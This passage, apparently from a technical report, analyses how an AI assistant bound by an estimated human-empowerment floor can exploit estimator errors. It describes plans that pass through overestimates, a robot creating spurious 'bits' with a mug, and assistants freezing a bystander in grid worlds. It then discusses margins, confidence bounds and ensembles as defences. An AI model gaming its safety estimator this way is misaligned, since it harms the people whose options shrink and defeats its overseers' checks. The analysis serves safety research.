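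If the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.5 bit to 0.25, plans that leave 2 bits rarely pass, even in a search through 1,000 of them. But plans that leave 2.5 bits now pass 2.3% of the time, so if there are 1,000 tempting plans of that kind, the assistant will find one that passes. Halving the error therefore halves the violation, from 1 bit to half a bit, but does not make a violation less likely.

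### When the floor is binding

An error of 0.2 bit in an empowerment estimate is often harmless. Suppose a person and an assistant share a workshop with 16 benches, and the person can work at any bench the assistant leaves free. The assistant earns a point for every bench it occupies. If its task needs only four, the person has 12 benches to choose from, or 3.58 bits of empowerment, and an error of 0.2 bit in either direction doesn't change whether the estimate meets a 3-bit floor.

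Now suppose the task could use all 16 benches. With a perfect estimator, the assistant takes eight and leaves eight, which gives the person exactly 3 bits, the floor. If the estimator is 0.2 bit too high, the assistant takes nine, because it estimates the remaining seven at 3.01 bits. The person then has only 2.81 bits, which is below the floor. If the estimator is 0.2 bit too low, the assistant takes only six benches and loses two points on the task.

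This follows from the definition of a binding constraint. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026), a paper on optimization with learned constraints, calls the difference between the true constraint and the learned one the residual. In the notation of the floor, the residual is

s = Ê − E

and it is optimistic when s is positive. If the task competes with the person's options, and the assistant can adjust its plan finely enough, it stops where the estimate has no slack left, at Ê = c. The person's true empowerment is then

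E = c − s

and every optimistic error becomes a violation of the same size. A plan with 0.5 bit of slack could absorb an error of 0.2. But the optimizer removes slack wherever slack costs reward.

The Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty weight on violations, can't correct this because it is adjusted using only the estimated shortfall. If the estimate is 0.2 bit too high, the multiplier settles at a value that holds the person's true empowerment at 2.8 bits, however long training runs.

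When the limit applies to an average, the assistant can meet it exactly by randomizing, even if it has only a few distinct plans. *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) uses a known result about constrained Markov decision processes with a limit on a long-run average. In general, an optimal policy takes a fixed action in every state except at most one, where it randomizes between two actions with probabilities that bring the average exactly to the limit.

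Suppose one plan leaves a person 4 bits of empowerment and another, more rewarding plan leaves 2, and the required average is 3. With correct estimates, the assistant uses each plan half the time. If the estimator gives 2.5 bits for the more rewarding plan, the assistant can use it two thirds of the time and still have an estimated average of 3, but the true average is 2.67. The error hides part of the loss and also lets the assistant use the harmful plan more often. Zhu and colleagues analysed how data errors affect the estimated reward of such policies, but explicitly did not address whether the policies still satisfy the limit.

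### An average that a few states can carry

A floor on an average has another weakness, because one very large error can pay for many small violations. Suppose the person has 2 bits in 99% of the states the assistant brings about. In the remaining 1%, the estimator outputs 102 bits for no good reason. The average is

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = 3 bits

so the plan meets the floor, although the person may never have had more than four options. The Donsker-Varadhan estimator described earlier can produce 29 bits by an accident of sampling. At 29 bits, spurious values in 3.7% of the states would be enough.

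The assistant can also cause such errors itself. If some arrangement of objects reliably triggers the huge estimate, the assistant can easily meet the floor by briefly putting the objects in that arrangement, and training will favour policies that do this.

The simplest defence is a ceiling on the estimate. If nobody in this setting ever has more than 16 options, the designer can replace every output above 4 bits with 4. The spurious states then have to make up half of the total instead of 1%. Enforcing the floor in every state removes the averaging, but the chance of rejecting a harmless plan then grows with the number of states it passes through. If a plan passes through 100 states that each leave the person 4 bits, and the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one estimate falls below the 3-bit floor.

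Spurious bits also turn up in experiments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained simulated robots to seek states from which they could carry out many distinguishable skills. The robots earned reward when a decoder correctly identified the skill from the robot's starting state and a later state. One robot was again the four-legged ant, in a closed arena with a ball. The sensible behaviour was to walk to the middle of the arena, where the ant had room to go in any direction.

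In one version of the method, when the decoder received all 42 features of the state, including the joint angles, the decoder and the ant's policies overfitted to tiny perturbations. A slight difference in posture was enough to identify a skill, so the estimated mutual information was high even though the ant hardly moved. Ji and colleagues avoided this by training the decoder on more varied starting points. They also added random noise to the states during its training, so that differences smaller than the noise could no longer identify a skill. They warn that without such a restriction, a sufficiently general decoder can give arbitrarily large estimates for skills that barely change anything.

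Ji and colleagues also compared their restricted decoder with a more flexible one. With the flexible decoder, the ant's estimated empowerment was higher but its behaviour was worse. They caution against comparing the sizes of estimates from different versions, so the behaviour is the better evidence. In a variant where only the ball's position counted, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 cells during training with the flexible decoder, compared with 539 with the restricted one. Mohamed and Rezende's older method gave very large estimates at the start of training, while its ants mostly stayed where they were.

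These robots were increasing their own empowerment, with no floor to satisfy. The result applies imperfectly to human empowerment because Ji and colleagues' method trained both ends of the channel, changing how the ant acted and how the decoder interpreted the outcome. An assistant usually can't retrain the person, but it can change the part of the world between the person's actions and their consequences. A household robot could shift a mug to one of eight positions a few millimetres apart, depending on which of eight gestures the person last made. An estimate based on a precise camera would then show 3 bits of influence, even if the robot had locked every door.

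The estimator would be right in this case, because the person really does control the mug. The mistake is to count that control at all, as it is with the colour of the wallpaper. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji et al.) proves that when states are continuous, a state can have unlimited potential empowerment and still be almost useless for later tasks.

In most of its tests, *Scaling Empowered Agents* dealt with this by counting only the position of the ball or of some blocks, and in Crafter only the contents of the agent's inventory. The paper left out health, hunger and thirst because control over those values includes the ability to make them worse. An assistant likewise should not meet the floor by giving its user more ways to fall ill.

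### Learning from noisy predictions

To know whether a plan will keep a person above the floor on average, the assistant needs to predict what happens long after its next action. It usually does this with a critic, a model trained to predict the total of some quantity over all future steps, given a state and an action. That quantity can be the person's shortfall below the floor. With a floor of 3 bits, a person with 2 bits has a shortfall of 1 bit, and a person with 3 bits or more has none.

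Training the critic on complete histories would be slow, so most methods use bootstrapping, which trains the critic on its own predictions. The target for the current state is the cost of this step plus the critic's prediction for the next state multiplied by a discount factor γ. When the assistant is trying to reduce its cost, the target uses the next action with the lowest predicted cost.

The predictions contain noise, and taking the lowest of several noisy numbers gives a result that is too low on average. Write Q(s′, a′) for the true future cost of action a′ in the next state s′, and ε for noise that averages zero for each action. Then

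average of [min over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) + ε)] ≤ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower prediction is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 only when both are too high, so it averages 9, even though each prediction on its own averages 10. With ten actions, the lowest prediction averages almost exactly 8.

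Bootstrapping then passes the error backwards. The low value for the next state lowers the target for the current state, which in turn lowers the target for the state before it. If taking the minimum lowers the prediction by δ at every step, the total bias approaches −γδ/(1 − γ), which is −99δ at a discount factor of 0.99. With the same discount factor, a person held at 2 bits forever has a total shortfall of 100, and a bias of half a bit per step would reduce the prediction to about 50.

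*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looked for this bias in two standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) keeps each policy update small so that its cost predictions stay roughly valid. PID Lagrangian adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint, in response to the size and trend of the current violation as well as accumulated past violations. The paper compared each critic's prediction with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. During training, both methods consistently underestimated the cost by a wide margin.

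They argue that this error explains much of the rule-breaking by such methods during training. The critic rates a high-reward action that breaks the limit as safe, so the policy adopts it. The critic then bases further predictions on the same error.

A correction called MICE keeps a memory of unsafe states the policy has recently visited. When the agent enters a state similar to those in memory, MICE adds an extra cost, which increases with the state's similarity to its ten nearest examples. It then compares the critic's prediction with costs from sampled episodes, raising the weight of the extra cost if the prediction is too low and lowering it if the prediction is too high.

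Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Four were navigation tasks, in which a robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards or circle an area without leaving it. The other four were running tasks with a speed limit. The critic's bias moved close to zero. MICE violated the cost limit less than the standard methods in the navigation tasks and not at all in the running tasks, and it earned about as much reward. PID Lagrangian earned more in one running task, but it did so by exceeding the cost limit. Comparing assistants by task reward alone would therefore favor one that exploits its estimator.

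Making the critic uniformly more cautious worked less well. Replacing the extra cost with a fixed constant lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Training two critics and using the higher prediction removed only part of the bias, because the critics' errors remained correlated.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. Gao and colleagues prove a bound on how far one policy update can exceed the cost limit. With their settings, the bound is about 1,400 times the largest expected change in cost caused by the new policy's choice of action in any state, minus the accumulated extra cost. If that change is 0.1, the policy could exceed its limit of 25 by up to 140 before the subtraction. Their proof that the critic converges assumes a finite world, a lookup table instead of a neural network, and infinitely many visits to every state.

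The more serious obstacle to using MICE for an empowerment floor is that it needs to observe true costs. The simulator reports each collision without error, so the algorithm can identify unsafe states and check the critic against reality. Nobody observes a person's empowerment this way. If the estimator that enforces the floor also supplies the costs, MICE can remove the bias that bootstrapping adds, but it can't detect that the estimates themselves are too high. It would store a state as unsafe only if the estimator already classified it as a violation.

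Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy, and suggest judging a state by its expected total cost instead. This averages out random errors but leaves consistent ones. They also suggest filling the memory from existing data when collecting unsafe examples would be impractical. That seems the better option for an empowerment floor, because a designer could start with situations that people have identified as disempowering, such as a locked room or a blocked account, without creating them first.

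Some estimates of empowerment don't rely on bootstrapping. A decoder bound computed from fresh recordings of the current state, for example, doesn't predict its own later outputs. Heitzig and Potham's measure, however, works backwards from the chance of attaining a goal one step later. If a trained model supplies those chances, and the calculation treats the person as always picking the most promising action, it takes the maximum of several noisy numbers. The measure then overestimates the person's power instead of bounding it from below.

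### How a floor differs from maximizing empowerment

An assistant that maximizes an estimate of human empowerment always has an incentive to exploit the estimator's errors, because a spurious bit raises its objective as much as a real one. If the assistant only has to keep the estimate at or above a floor c, that incentive disappears once the estimate reaches c, because additional bits don't improve its objective. The incentive never arises if pursuing the task wouldn't push the estimate below c.

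This makes a floor look safer than it may be. A household robot that goes six months without violating the floor may never have had a task where a violation would have helped. The first time it can finish a job faster by locking the workshop, the floor binds, and the optimizer starts to search among plans that the estimator has not evaluated before.

When the floor binds, it is in one respect worse than maximization. A maximizer selects plans with high estimates, which usually reflect some real empowerment as well as some error. Under a binding floor, the task reward favors plans that take options away from people. The highest-reward plans that pass therefore tend to combine low true empowerment with a large overestimate.

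Gradually raising the weight on estimated empowerment can also lead the assistant to exploit estimator error. Suppose a person has 2 bits of empowerment and the required minimum is 3. The assistant can raise the estimate to 3 by unlocking the workshop, which gives the person a real bit but reduces task reward by 5 points, or by letting the person's gestures decide between two positions for the mug, which reduces it by 1 point. Once the weight rises above 1 point per bit, the assistant chooses the mug. The estimate then reaches 3, and the weight stops rising well before the 5 points per bit at which the assistant would unlock the workshop.

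As the weight on estimated empowerment rises, the assistant raises the estimate to the floor in whichever way loses the fewest points. A maximizer with a fixed bonus of 2 points per bit would also choose the mug over the workshop, and would then add every further spurious bit that loses it less than 2 points. The floor limits how many spurious bits the assistant has a reason to create, but one is enough to cause the violation.

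### People the estimator leaves out

The errors described so far are in estimates that the estimator produces, but an estimator for one person produces no estimate for anyone else. The effect on the optimizer is the same as if everyone else's estimate always passed. Even with a perfect estimator, an assistant can keep its user at exactly 3 bits while taking away a colleague's last option.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measured how often something like this happens. The researchers generated five-by-five grid worlds containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander each walked towards their own goals. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander's empowerment played no part in the assistant's training. The researchers then counted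 the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had if the assistant had acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
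| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ reliably only in the last two rows, where the assistant is most capable. The researchers suggest that the goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The empowerment maximizer calculates the user's options assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for those movements.

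Neither assistant had a floor, but the right-hand column probably better shows how an assistant with one would behave. Such an assistant pursues a task, and once the user's estimated empowerment meets the floor, only the task determines what it does. A floor for the user alone gives it no reason to stop freezing the bystander.

In the layouts with the largest losses, the bystander lost influence in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another narrowed a passage with boxes and then stood in it. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared there. The researchers describe this case as omission, not interference. It counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which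 would sometimes have freed the bystander. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the case would show no loss of influence.

A floor set at a fixed number of bits doesn't depend on such a comparison. If it covered the trapped bystander, the bystander would start below it, and the assistant would have to move the box to comply. But some people would be below the floor for reasons the assistant can't fix, such as an illness or accident.

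The researchers also tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment maximizer had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. A sum also lets one person's gain offset another's loss, which separate floors would not. But separate floors require an estimate for each person, and the researchers point out that an assistant may not know what actions each bystander can take. The assistant would have to estimate the influence of people it has hardly observed, and the optimizer could exploit the errors in each additional estimate.

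## Pessimistic estimates: subtracting a margin for uncertainty

Since an optimizer tends to settle on plans whose empowerment the estimator overstates, the obvious defence is to ask for more than the floor. A pessimistic floor allows a plan only if its estimate still meets the floor after a deduction for uncertainty:

Ê(s) − z σ(s) ≥ c

The margin is z σ(s), where σ(s) is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error in state s, and z is a multiple that the designer chooses. With a floor of 3 bits, a standard error of 0.5 bit and z = 1, a plan needs an estimate of at least 3.5 bits. Statisticians call the left-hand side a lower confidence bound, because for a large enough z the true empowerment is very probably above it.

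### A longer search needs a larger multiple

In the running example, 1,000 tempting plans each leave the person 2 bits, and about 23 of them pass a plain 3-bit floor. Suppose the designer wants to cut the expected number of false passes from 23 to 0.05, so that the chance of even one is at most 5%. Each plan may then pass with a probability of only 0.05/1,000, or one in 20,000. A normally distributed error exceeds 3.89 standard errors that often, so the estimate must reach

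2 + 3.89 × 0.5 ≈ 3.95 bits

which is a margin of 0.95 bit. The same calculation gives the margin for shorter and longer searches. The last column gives the margin that would also stop plans lying just below the floor.

| Plans searched | Standard errors needed | Margin against 2-bit plans | Margin against any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | none | 0.82 bits |
| 10 | 2.58 | 0.29 bits | 1.29 bits |
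| 100 | 3.29 | 0.65 bits | 1.65 bits |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 0.95 bits | 1.95 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 1.66 bits | 2.66 bits |

At a threshold of 3.95 bits, a plan that leaves 2.9 bits still passes 1.8% of the time, so a search through 1,000 such plans would find about 18 that pass. The 0.95-bit margin therefore protects the person from plans that fall a whole bit below the floor, but not from plans that fall a tenth of a bit below it. Full protection would take a threshold of 4.95 bits, but the person started with only 4, so the assistant would nearly always refuse even to leave things as they are.

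The multiple grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. The same multiple works when the errors are correlated, because correlation clusters the false passes without changing their expected number. But setting it requires knowing how many plans the optimizer considered, and an assistant trained by gradient descent never lists them.

The calculation also assumes that the errors stay normally distributed far out in the tail, where data are scarce. Suppose the errors have the same standard deviation but follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces large errors more often. Without a margin, 2.5% of the 2-bit plans pass instead of 2.3%, a difference that few tests would detect. With the 0.95-bit margin, about 2 plans in 1,000 pass instead of 0.05 in 1,000, which is 40 times as many.

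Engineers have used this kind of rule for years in safe Bayesian optimization, which tunes a machine or a medical treatment by trial while avoiding settings that perform below a threshold. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, uses a lower bound of the estimate minus β standard errors. In theory, β must be large enough for the bound to hold for every setting in every round at once. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports that programmers instead fix β at 2, 3 or 4. With β = 2, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of the paper's 10,000 runs on a test function.

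To calculate a valid β, the user has to know beforehand a limit on how irregular the unknown function is. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure safety in practice if it depends on such a limit. Fiedler and colleagues' alternative needs only a limit on how fast performance changes from one setting to the next. That is reasonable for a motor but much less so for a person's options, since turning one key can take someone from sixteen options to one.

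### Where the standard error comes from

The decoder bound has the simplest standard error. If the distribution of actions is fixed, the only uncertain part of the bound is an average of n log-probabilities on held-out recordings, so the standard error is the standard deviation of those log-probabilities divided by √n. For the two buttons that work 90% of the time, a correct decoder gives a log-probability of −0.15 when the right door opens and −3.32 when the wrong one does. The standard deviation is 0.95, so 100 presses give a standard error of about 0.1 bit.

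This formula can fail on small samples. If the right door happens to open on all ten presses, the ten scores are identical, so the calculated standard error is zero and no multiple of it provides any margin. A safer interval allows for bad outcomes that haven't occurred yet.

Bootstrapping is a common way to get a standard error for estimators that aren't simple averages. It draws new data sets from the original with repetition and measures how much the estimate varies. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, show that this fails badly for an estimator based on distances between neighbouring data points. With 200 data points and a true mutual information of 0.32 bits, the bootstrapped estimate was 1.32 ± 0.21 bits, because the repeated points look like very precise structure. They recommend splitting the data into subsets that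 don't overlap, measuring the variance of the estimates across subsets, and scaling it to the full sample, since variance is inversely proportional to the number of data points.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) extends this to neural networks. The procedure estimates the mutual information on the whole data set, then on halves, thirds and so on down to tenths. If the estimates change linearly with the number of subsets, it extrapolates to unlimited data. Otherwise it reports failure, which is useful for a floor because the assistant can treat a failure as a refusal.

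One test used pairs of distorted images that shared only the digit they showed. With ten equally likely digits, the true value is 3.32 bits, and the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 from 16,384 pairs. Subtracting a margin with z = 2 gives 3.13 − 0.24 = 2.89 bits, so a 3-bit floor would reject the estimate even though the true value meets it. The procedure works well only when the two variables are related through a few hidden factors. With ten hidden factors, 256 samples were enough to recover 4 bits from data with 500 dimensions. With 100 factors, even about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the information. The procedure reports the training-data estimate at the point where the held-out estimate peaks, so the result isn't a strict lower bound.

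### Where the standard error is too small

Splitting the data shows how much the estimate would change with other data from the same source, but it can't reveal an error that all the data share. If every recording predates a plan to lock the workshop, ten estimators trained on ten subsets will all learn that people who walk there get in. All ten will be wrong, but the standard error will be small because they agree closely.

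Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this gap is built into the usual methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, including the ensembles many designers would use to obtain σ. These methods capture some of the variation between trained models but leave out bias, the error that remains after averaging over all of them. In their demonstration, networks were trained to fit a curve with one steep, wiggly stretch. The training methods favoured smooth functions, so the networks all missed that stretch in the same way, and the reported model uncertainty stayed low there.

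An optimizer makes the problem worse by moving towards such places. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) measured how well uncertainty estimates track the real errors of a learned model of the world. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the rank correlation was 0.82 on data collected by unfamiliar policies, but fell to 0.61 on the behaviour of policies selected because they exploited the model's errors. For a hopping robot, it stayed at 0.79. The paper also found that successful uncertainty measures can be low far from the training data.

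If the true standard deviation is 1 bit where the estimator reports 0.5, about 26 of the 1,000 two-bit plans pass the 3.95-bit threshold, slightly more than passed with no margin when the error was half as large. According to *MOPO* (2020), which presents a method for learning from recorded data, subtracting an uncertainty penalty yields a true lower bound if the penalty is at least as large as the model's effective error in every state and for every action. Meeting that condition would prevent this failure, but checking it would require knowing the errors.

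If the margin varies between plans, the optimizer can exploit the reported standard error as well as the estimate. With z = 1.89, a plan estimated at 3.3 bits passes if its reported standard error is 0.1 bit but fails if it is 0.5. The designer can limit this by setting a minimum standard error, or by basing the margin on measured errors, as conformal methods do.

The deduction for uncertainty belongs in the constraint, not in the reward, whatever its size. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, just as it can outweigh a bonus for human empowerment. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that a camera-guided controller trained with an uncertainty penalty in its reward still failed often. A separate filter that took uncertainty into account was more effective.

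### How many bits a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that without these assumptions, a lower bound on mutual information estimated from N recorded pairs of action and outcome can grow no faster than the logarithm of N. This limit applies to any distribution-free procedure, meaning one that works for any world and any person and returns a number of bits that, with high confidence, is no larger than the true mutual information.

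For estimators that compare real pairs with shuffled ones, the number of shuffled pairs limits how much empowerment can be certified. When a person has k equally likely, reliable options, one shuffled pair in k matches by chance. If a sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs contains no match, we can infer that matches are rarer than roughly one in 1,000, but not that they are rarer than one in a billion. The sample can therefore certify only about log2 1,000, or 10 bits, however many options the person has.

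McAllester and Stratos's proof generalizes this. Let p be the distribution of real pairs and q the distribution of shuffled pairs, so that the mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. The proof replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. This mixture gives every pair at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the divergence of p from the mixture can't exceed log N. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from p, in which case they look exactly like draws from q. A procedure that is almost always right about the mixture must therefore stay below log N on data from q, even if the true divergence is enormous.

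At this rate, certifying 10 bits takes about a thousand samples (2^10 = 1,024) and certifying 20 bits takes about a million. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for methods that have only samples from both distributions. McAllester and Stratos's theorem, which covers every possible procedure, gives a looser limit. It assumes at least 50 independent samples and a procedure that is right at least 99% of the time for every distribution. With a probability of at least 96%, the procedure's answer is then at most 2 ln N + 5 in natural units, or 2 log2 N + 7.2 bits. A thousand samples might therefore certify as many as 27 bits, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially, doubling with every two further bits.

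A floor of 3 or 4 bits is far below either limit. The limits matter when the person's actions are long or varied, such as typing a paragraph or making a series of twenty choices. Both limits are best cases, and a real guarantee usually takes more data.

These limits can be avoided if the actions and outcomes are known to be discrete and few. For that case, Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013) derive intervals in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* that need no other assumption about the distribution. One of their examples is equivalent to the two buttons that work 90% of the time, where the true value is 0.53 bits. After 100,000 presses, their simplest formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.69 bits, and a sharper calculation narrows this to 0.52 to 0.55. To estimate the value to within half a bit, the simple formula requires about 110,000 presses for eight actions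 and eight outcomes, and about 550,000 for sixteen of each.

Knowing the distribution of actions helps far more. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* that the need for exponentially many samples applies to methods that have no formula for the distribution of either variable. A designer who asks people to press randomly assigned buttons has such a formula, so only the decoder's average score is uncertain. If the decoder never gives any button a probability below 1%, each score lies between −6.64 and 0. By a standard inequality for averages of bounded numbers, which McAllester and Stratos also use, about 330 held-out presses are enough to estimate the average to within half a bit. Covering 1,000 plans at once would take about 940 presses per plan.

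This works even for large amounts of empowerment. Suppose a person makes twenty yes-or-no choices, assigned at random, so that H(A | s) is 20 bits. The decoder gives its best guess a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% over the million or so other sequences. If it guesses correctly in all of 1,000 fresh tests, then with 95% confidence its error rate is below 0.3% and the person has at least 19.9 bits of empowerment. A shuffling method would need about a million samples, although the decoder needs training data in addition to the 1,000 tests.

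Brekelmans and colleagues can bound the mutual information from above as well as from below if the designer knows the probability of every outcome given every action. An engineer may know how often a switch fails. But what happens an hour after a person acts usually depends on other people and the assistant itself, and nobody has a formula for those probabilities.

An estimator can also be accurate without offering a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested one that trains two models to predict a variable, only one of which is given the second variable, and subtracts their prediction losses. On artificial data with 106 natural units of mutual information, it estimated 104. A contrastive estimator trained on the same batches of 128 samples estimated 4.85, which is ln 128. The subtraction method can overestimate as well as underestimate, so a minimum enforced on its estimates would still need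 a margin for error.

### A pessimistic constraint followed by a test

The working system closest to a pessimistic empowerment floor limits how harmful a language model's answers are. It builds on Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that trains two models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. The language model then learns to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a threshold τ.

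Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin and a test. Their method, HC-RLHF, first sets aside some of the prompts. It trains on the rest under the constraint

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

Cost should be low, whereas empowerment should be high, so here the margin is added instead of subtracted. K is four times what a statistical test on a single training batch would require, plus twice what the final test will require. The researchers chose these factors by experiment, to allow for the many versions of the model tried during training. With batches of 128 answers, 4,000 prompts set aside and 90% confidence, K would be about 0.5.

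The trained model then answers the prompts set aside. HC-RLHF uses Student's t-test to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is at most τ, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". Chittepu and colleagues prove that, if the average cost in the test is normally distributed, the probability of returning a model that violates the constraint is at most δ, a number the user picks.

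This final test doesn't need a larger multiple after a longer search, because it examines one candidate on data that the search never used. That no longer holds if the developers keep testing new candidates after each failure. With δ = 0.1, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe candidates passes could be 65%, even if each is tested on fresh prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They ran 30 trials with the smallest to check the guarantee, using 1,000 training prompts, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. No trial returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the promised limit of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials include no example of the method rejecting an unsafe one.

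In a second experiment, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B with five increasingly strict thresholds. Safe RLHF met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF's failures are what one would expect from a binding constraint without a margin, although one run per threshold is weak evidence.

They also used GPT-4 to compare answers from the two versions of LLaMA3.2-3B. The first two rows of the table cover 100 randomly chosen prompts, and the third covers prompts about crime, privacy, insults and similar subjects.

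| What GPT-4 judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall, on safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |

When both answers were safe, the trained reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer as more helpful in 70% of cases for LLaMA and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. The margin itself can't explain this, because a tighter constraint leaves fewer policies to choose from and so can't raise the highest attainable reward. The gain probably comes from differences in how the models were trained, so it isn't a reason to expect a margin to make an assistant more helpful.

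### What the guarantee leaves out

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the cost model's score for an answer, not the harm the answer does. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, a larger test only increases confidence in the wrong number. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes two errors in Safe RLHF's cost model. The model can score an answer as unsafe, even though people labelled it safe, merely because it was slightly worse than another safe answer. It also gives too much weight to alarming keywords.

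Nothing in Chittepu and colleagues' training data ties the threshold τ = 0 to a particular amount of harm. They train the cost model only on which of two answers is more harmful, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. They also dropped the extra training terms that Safe RLHF uses to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The contrastive estimate of human empowerment from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has the same problem because it is correct only up to an unknown constant. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead trains its cost model on absolute labels of safe and harmful, and its outputs match human judgments about 92% of the time. The equivalent for empowerment would be to train on situations in which somebody has counted the person's options.

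The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and it limits only the average cost. A limit on the whole distribution of costs would better suit a floor that has to hold in every state. A follow-up method called RAD sets such a limit, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

### Using the scheme for empowerment

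To turn HC-RLHF into an empowerment floor, a designer would replace the cost with the person's shortfall in bits and keep both the pessimistic training and the final test. HC-RLHF does not address error in the learned model, and this would remain the main weakness for most estimators. The decoder bound with a fixed distribution of actions is an exception, because a bad decoder only lowers the bound. A lower confidence bound on the bound's held-out average is therefore also a lower confidence bound on the person's empowerment, averaged over the situations tested.

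However, this requires a much more demanding test. A language model can answer 4,000 prompts without involving any people, but the decoder's scores have to come from real people carrying out assigned actions while the candidate assistant is running. The t-test also requires independent samples. If 4,000 recordings come from ten households, and the assistant affects members of a household similarly, the effective sample size may be closer to ten. If the designer uses simulated people instead, the guarantee covers only the simulation.

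The designer also has to decide what happens when the test fails. Chittepu and colleagues count "No Solution Found" as safe by definition, since the developers can return to the original model. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also uses a fallback, but while the system is running. Before each action, its agent checks a pessimistic prediction of future cost. If the check fails, the agent switches to a policy already known to be safe and keeps following it. But somebody who relies on an assistant to open doors or operate a wheelchair may fall below the floor as soon as the assistant stops. For that person, the fallback has to be an assistant that already meets the floor, and the designer needs evidence that it does from a source other than the same doubtful estimator.

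## Ensembles of estimators and the errors they share

An ensemble is a group of estimators trained separately to measure the same quantity. If the members make different errors, averaging cancels much of the error, and a plan that exploits an error in one member usually won't work on the others. If they all make the same error, the ensemble is as easy to exploit as a single estimator, and the members' agreement makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

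### Building and combining an ensemble

The least demanding way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times on the same recordings, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data. A designer can also give each member a different sample of the recordings or a different architecture. The most demanding option is to start each member from a different network, each pretrained separately on a large general data set.

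Sharing parameters among an ensemble's members saves memory but makes the members less varied. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) fits ten reward models, which score a language model's answers, into 9 gigabytes instead of 90 by attaching ten small output layers to one frozen language model. Only 20,480 parameters can differ, so all ten reward models share any errors in the frozen model's representations.

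The designer also has to combine the members' estimates into one. The table compares three ways to do this for an ensemble of four members, each with a standard error of 0.5 bit, and a 3-bit floor with no added margin. False passes are the number expected among the 1,000 tempting plans that leave 2 bits. False rejections are calculated for a harmless plan that leaves 12 outcomes, or 3.58 bits. The spread is the standard deviation of the four estimates.

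| Rule | False passes, independent errors | False passes, correlation 0.5 | False rejections, independent errors | False rejections, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimator | 23 | 23 | 12% | 12% |
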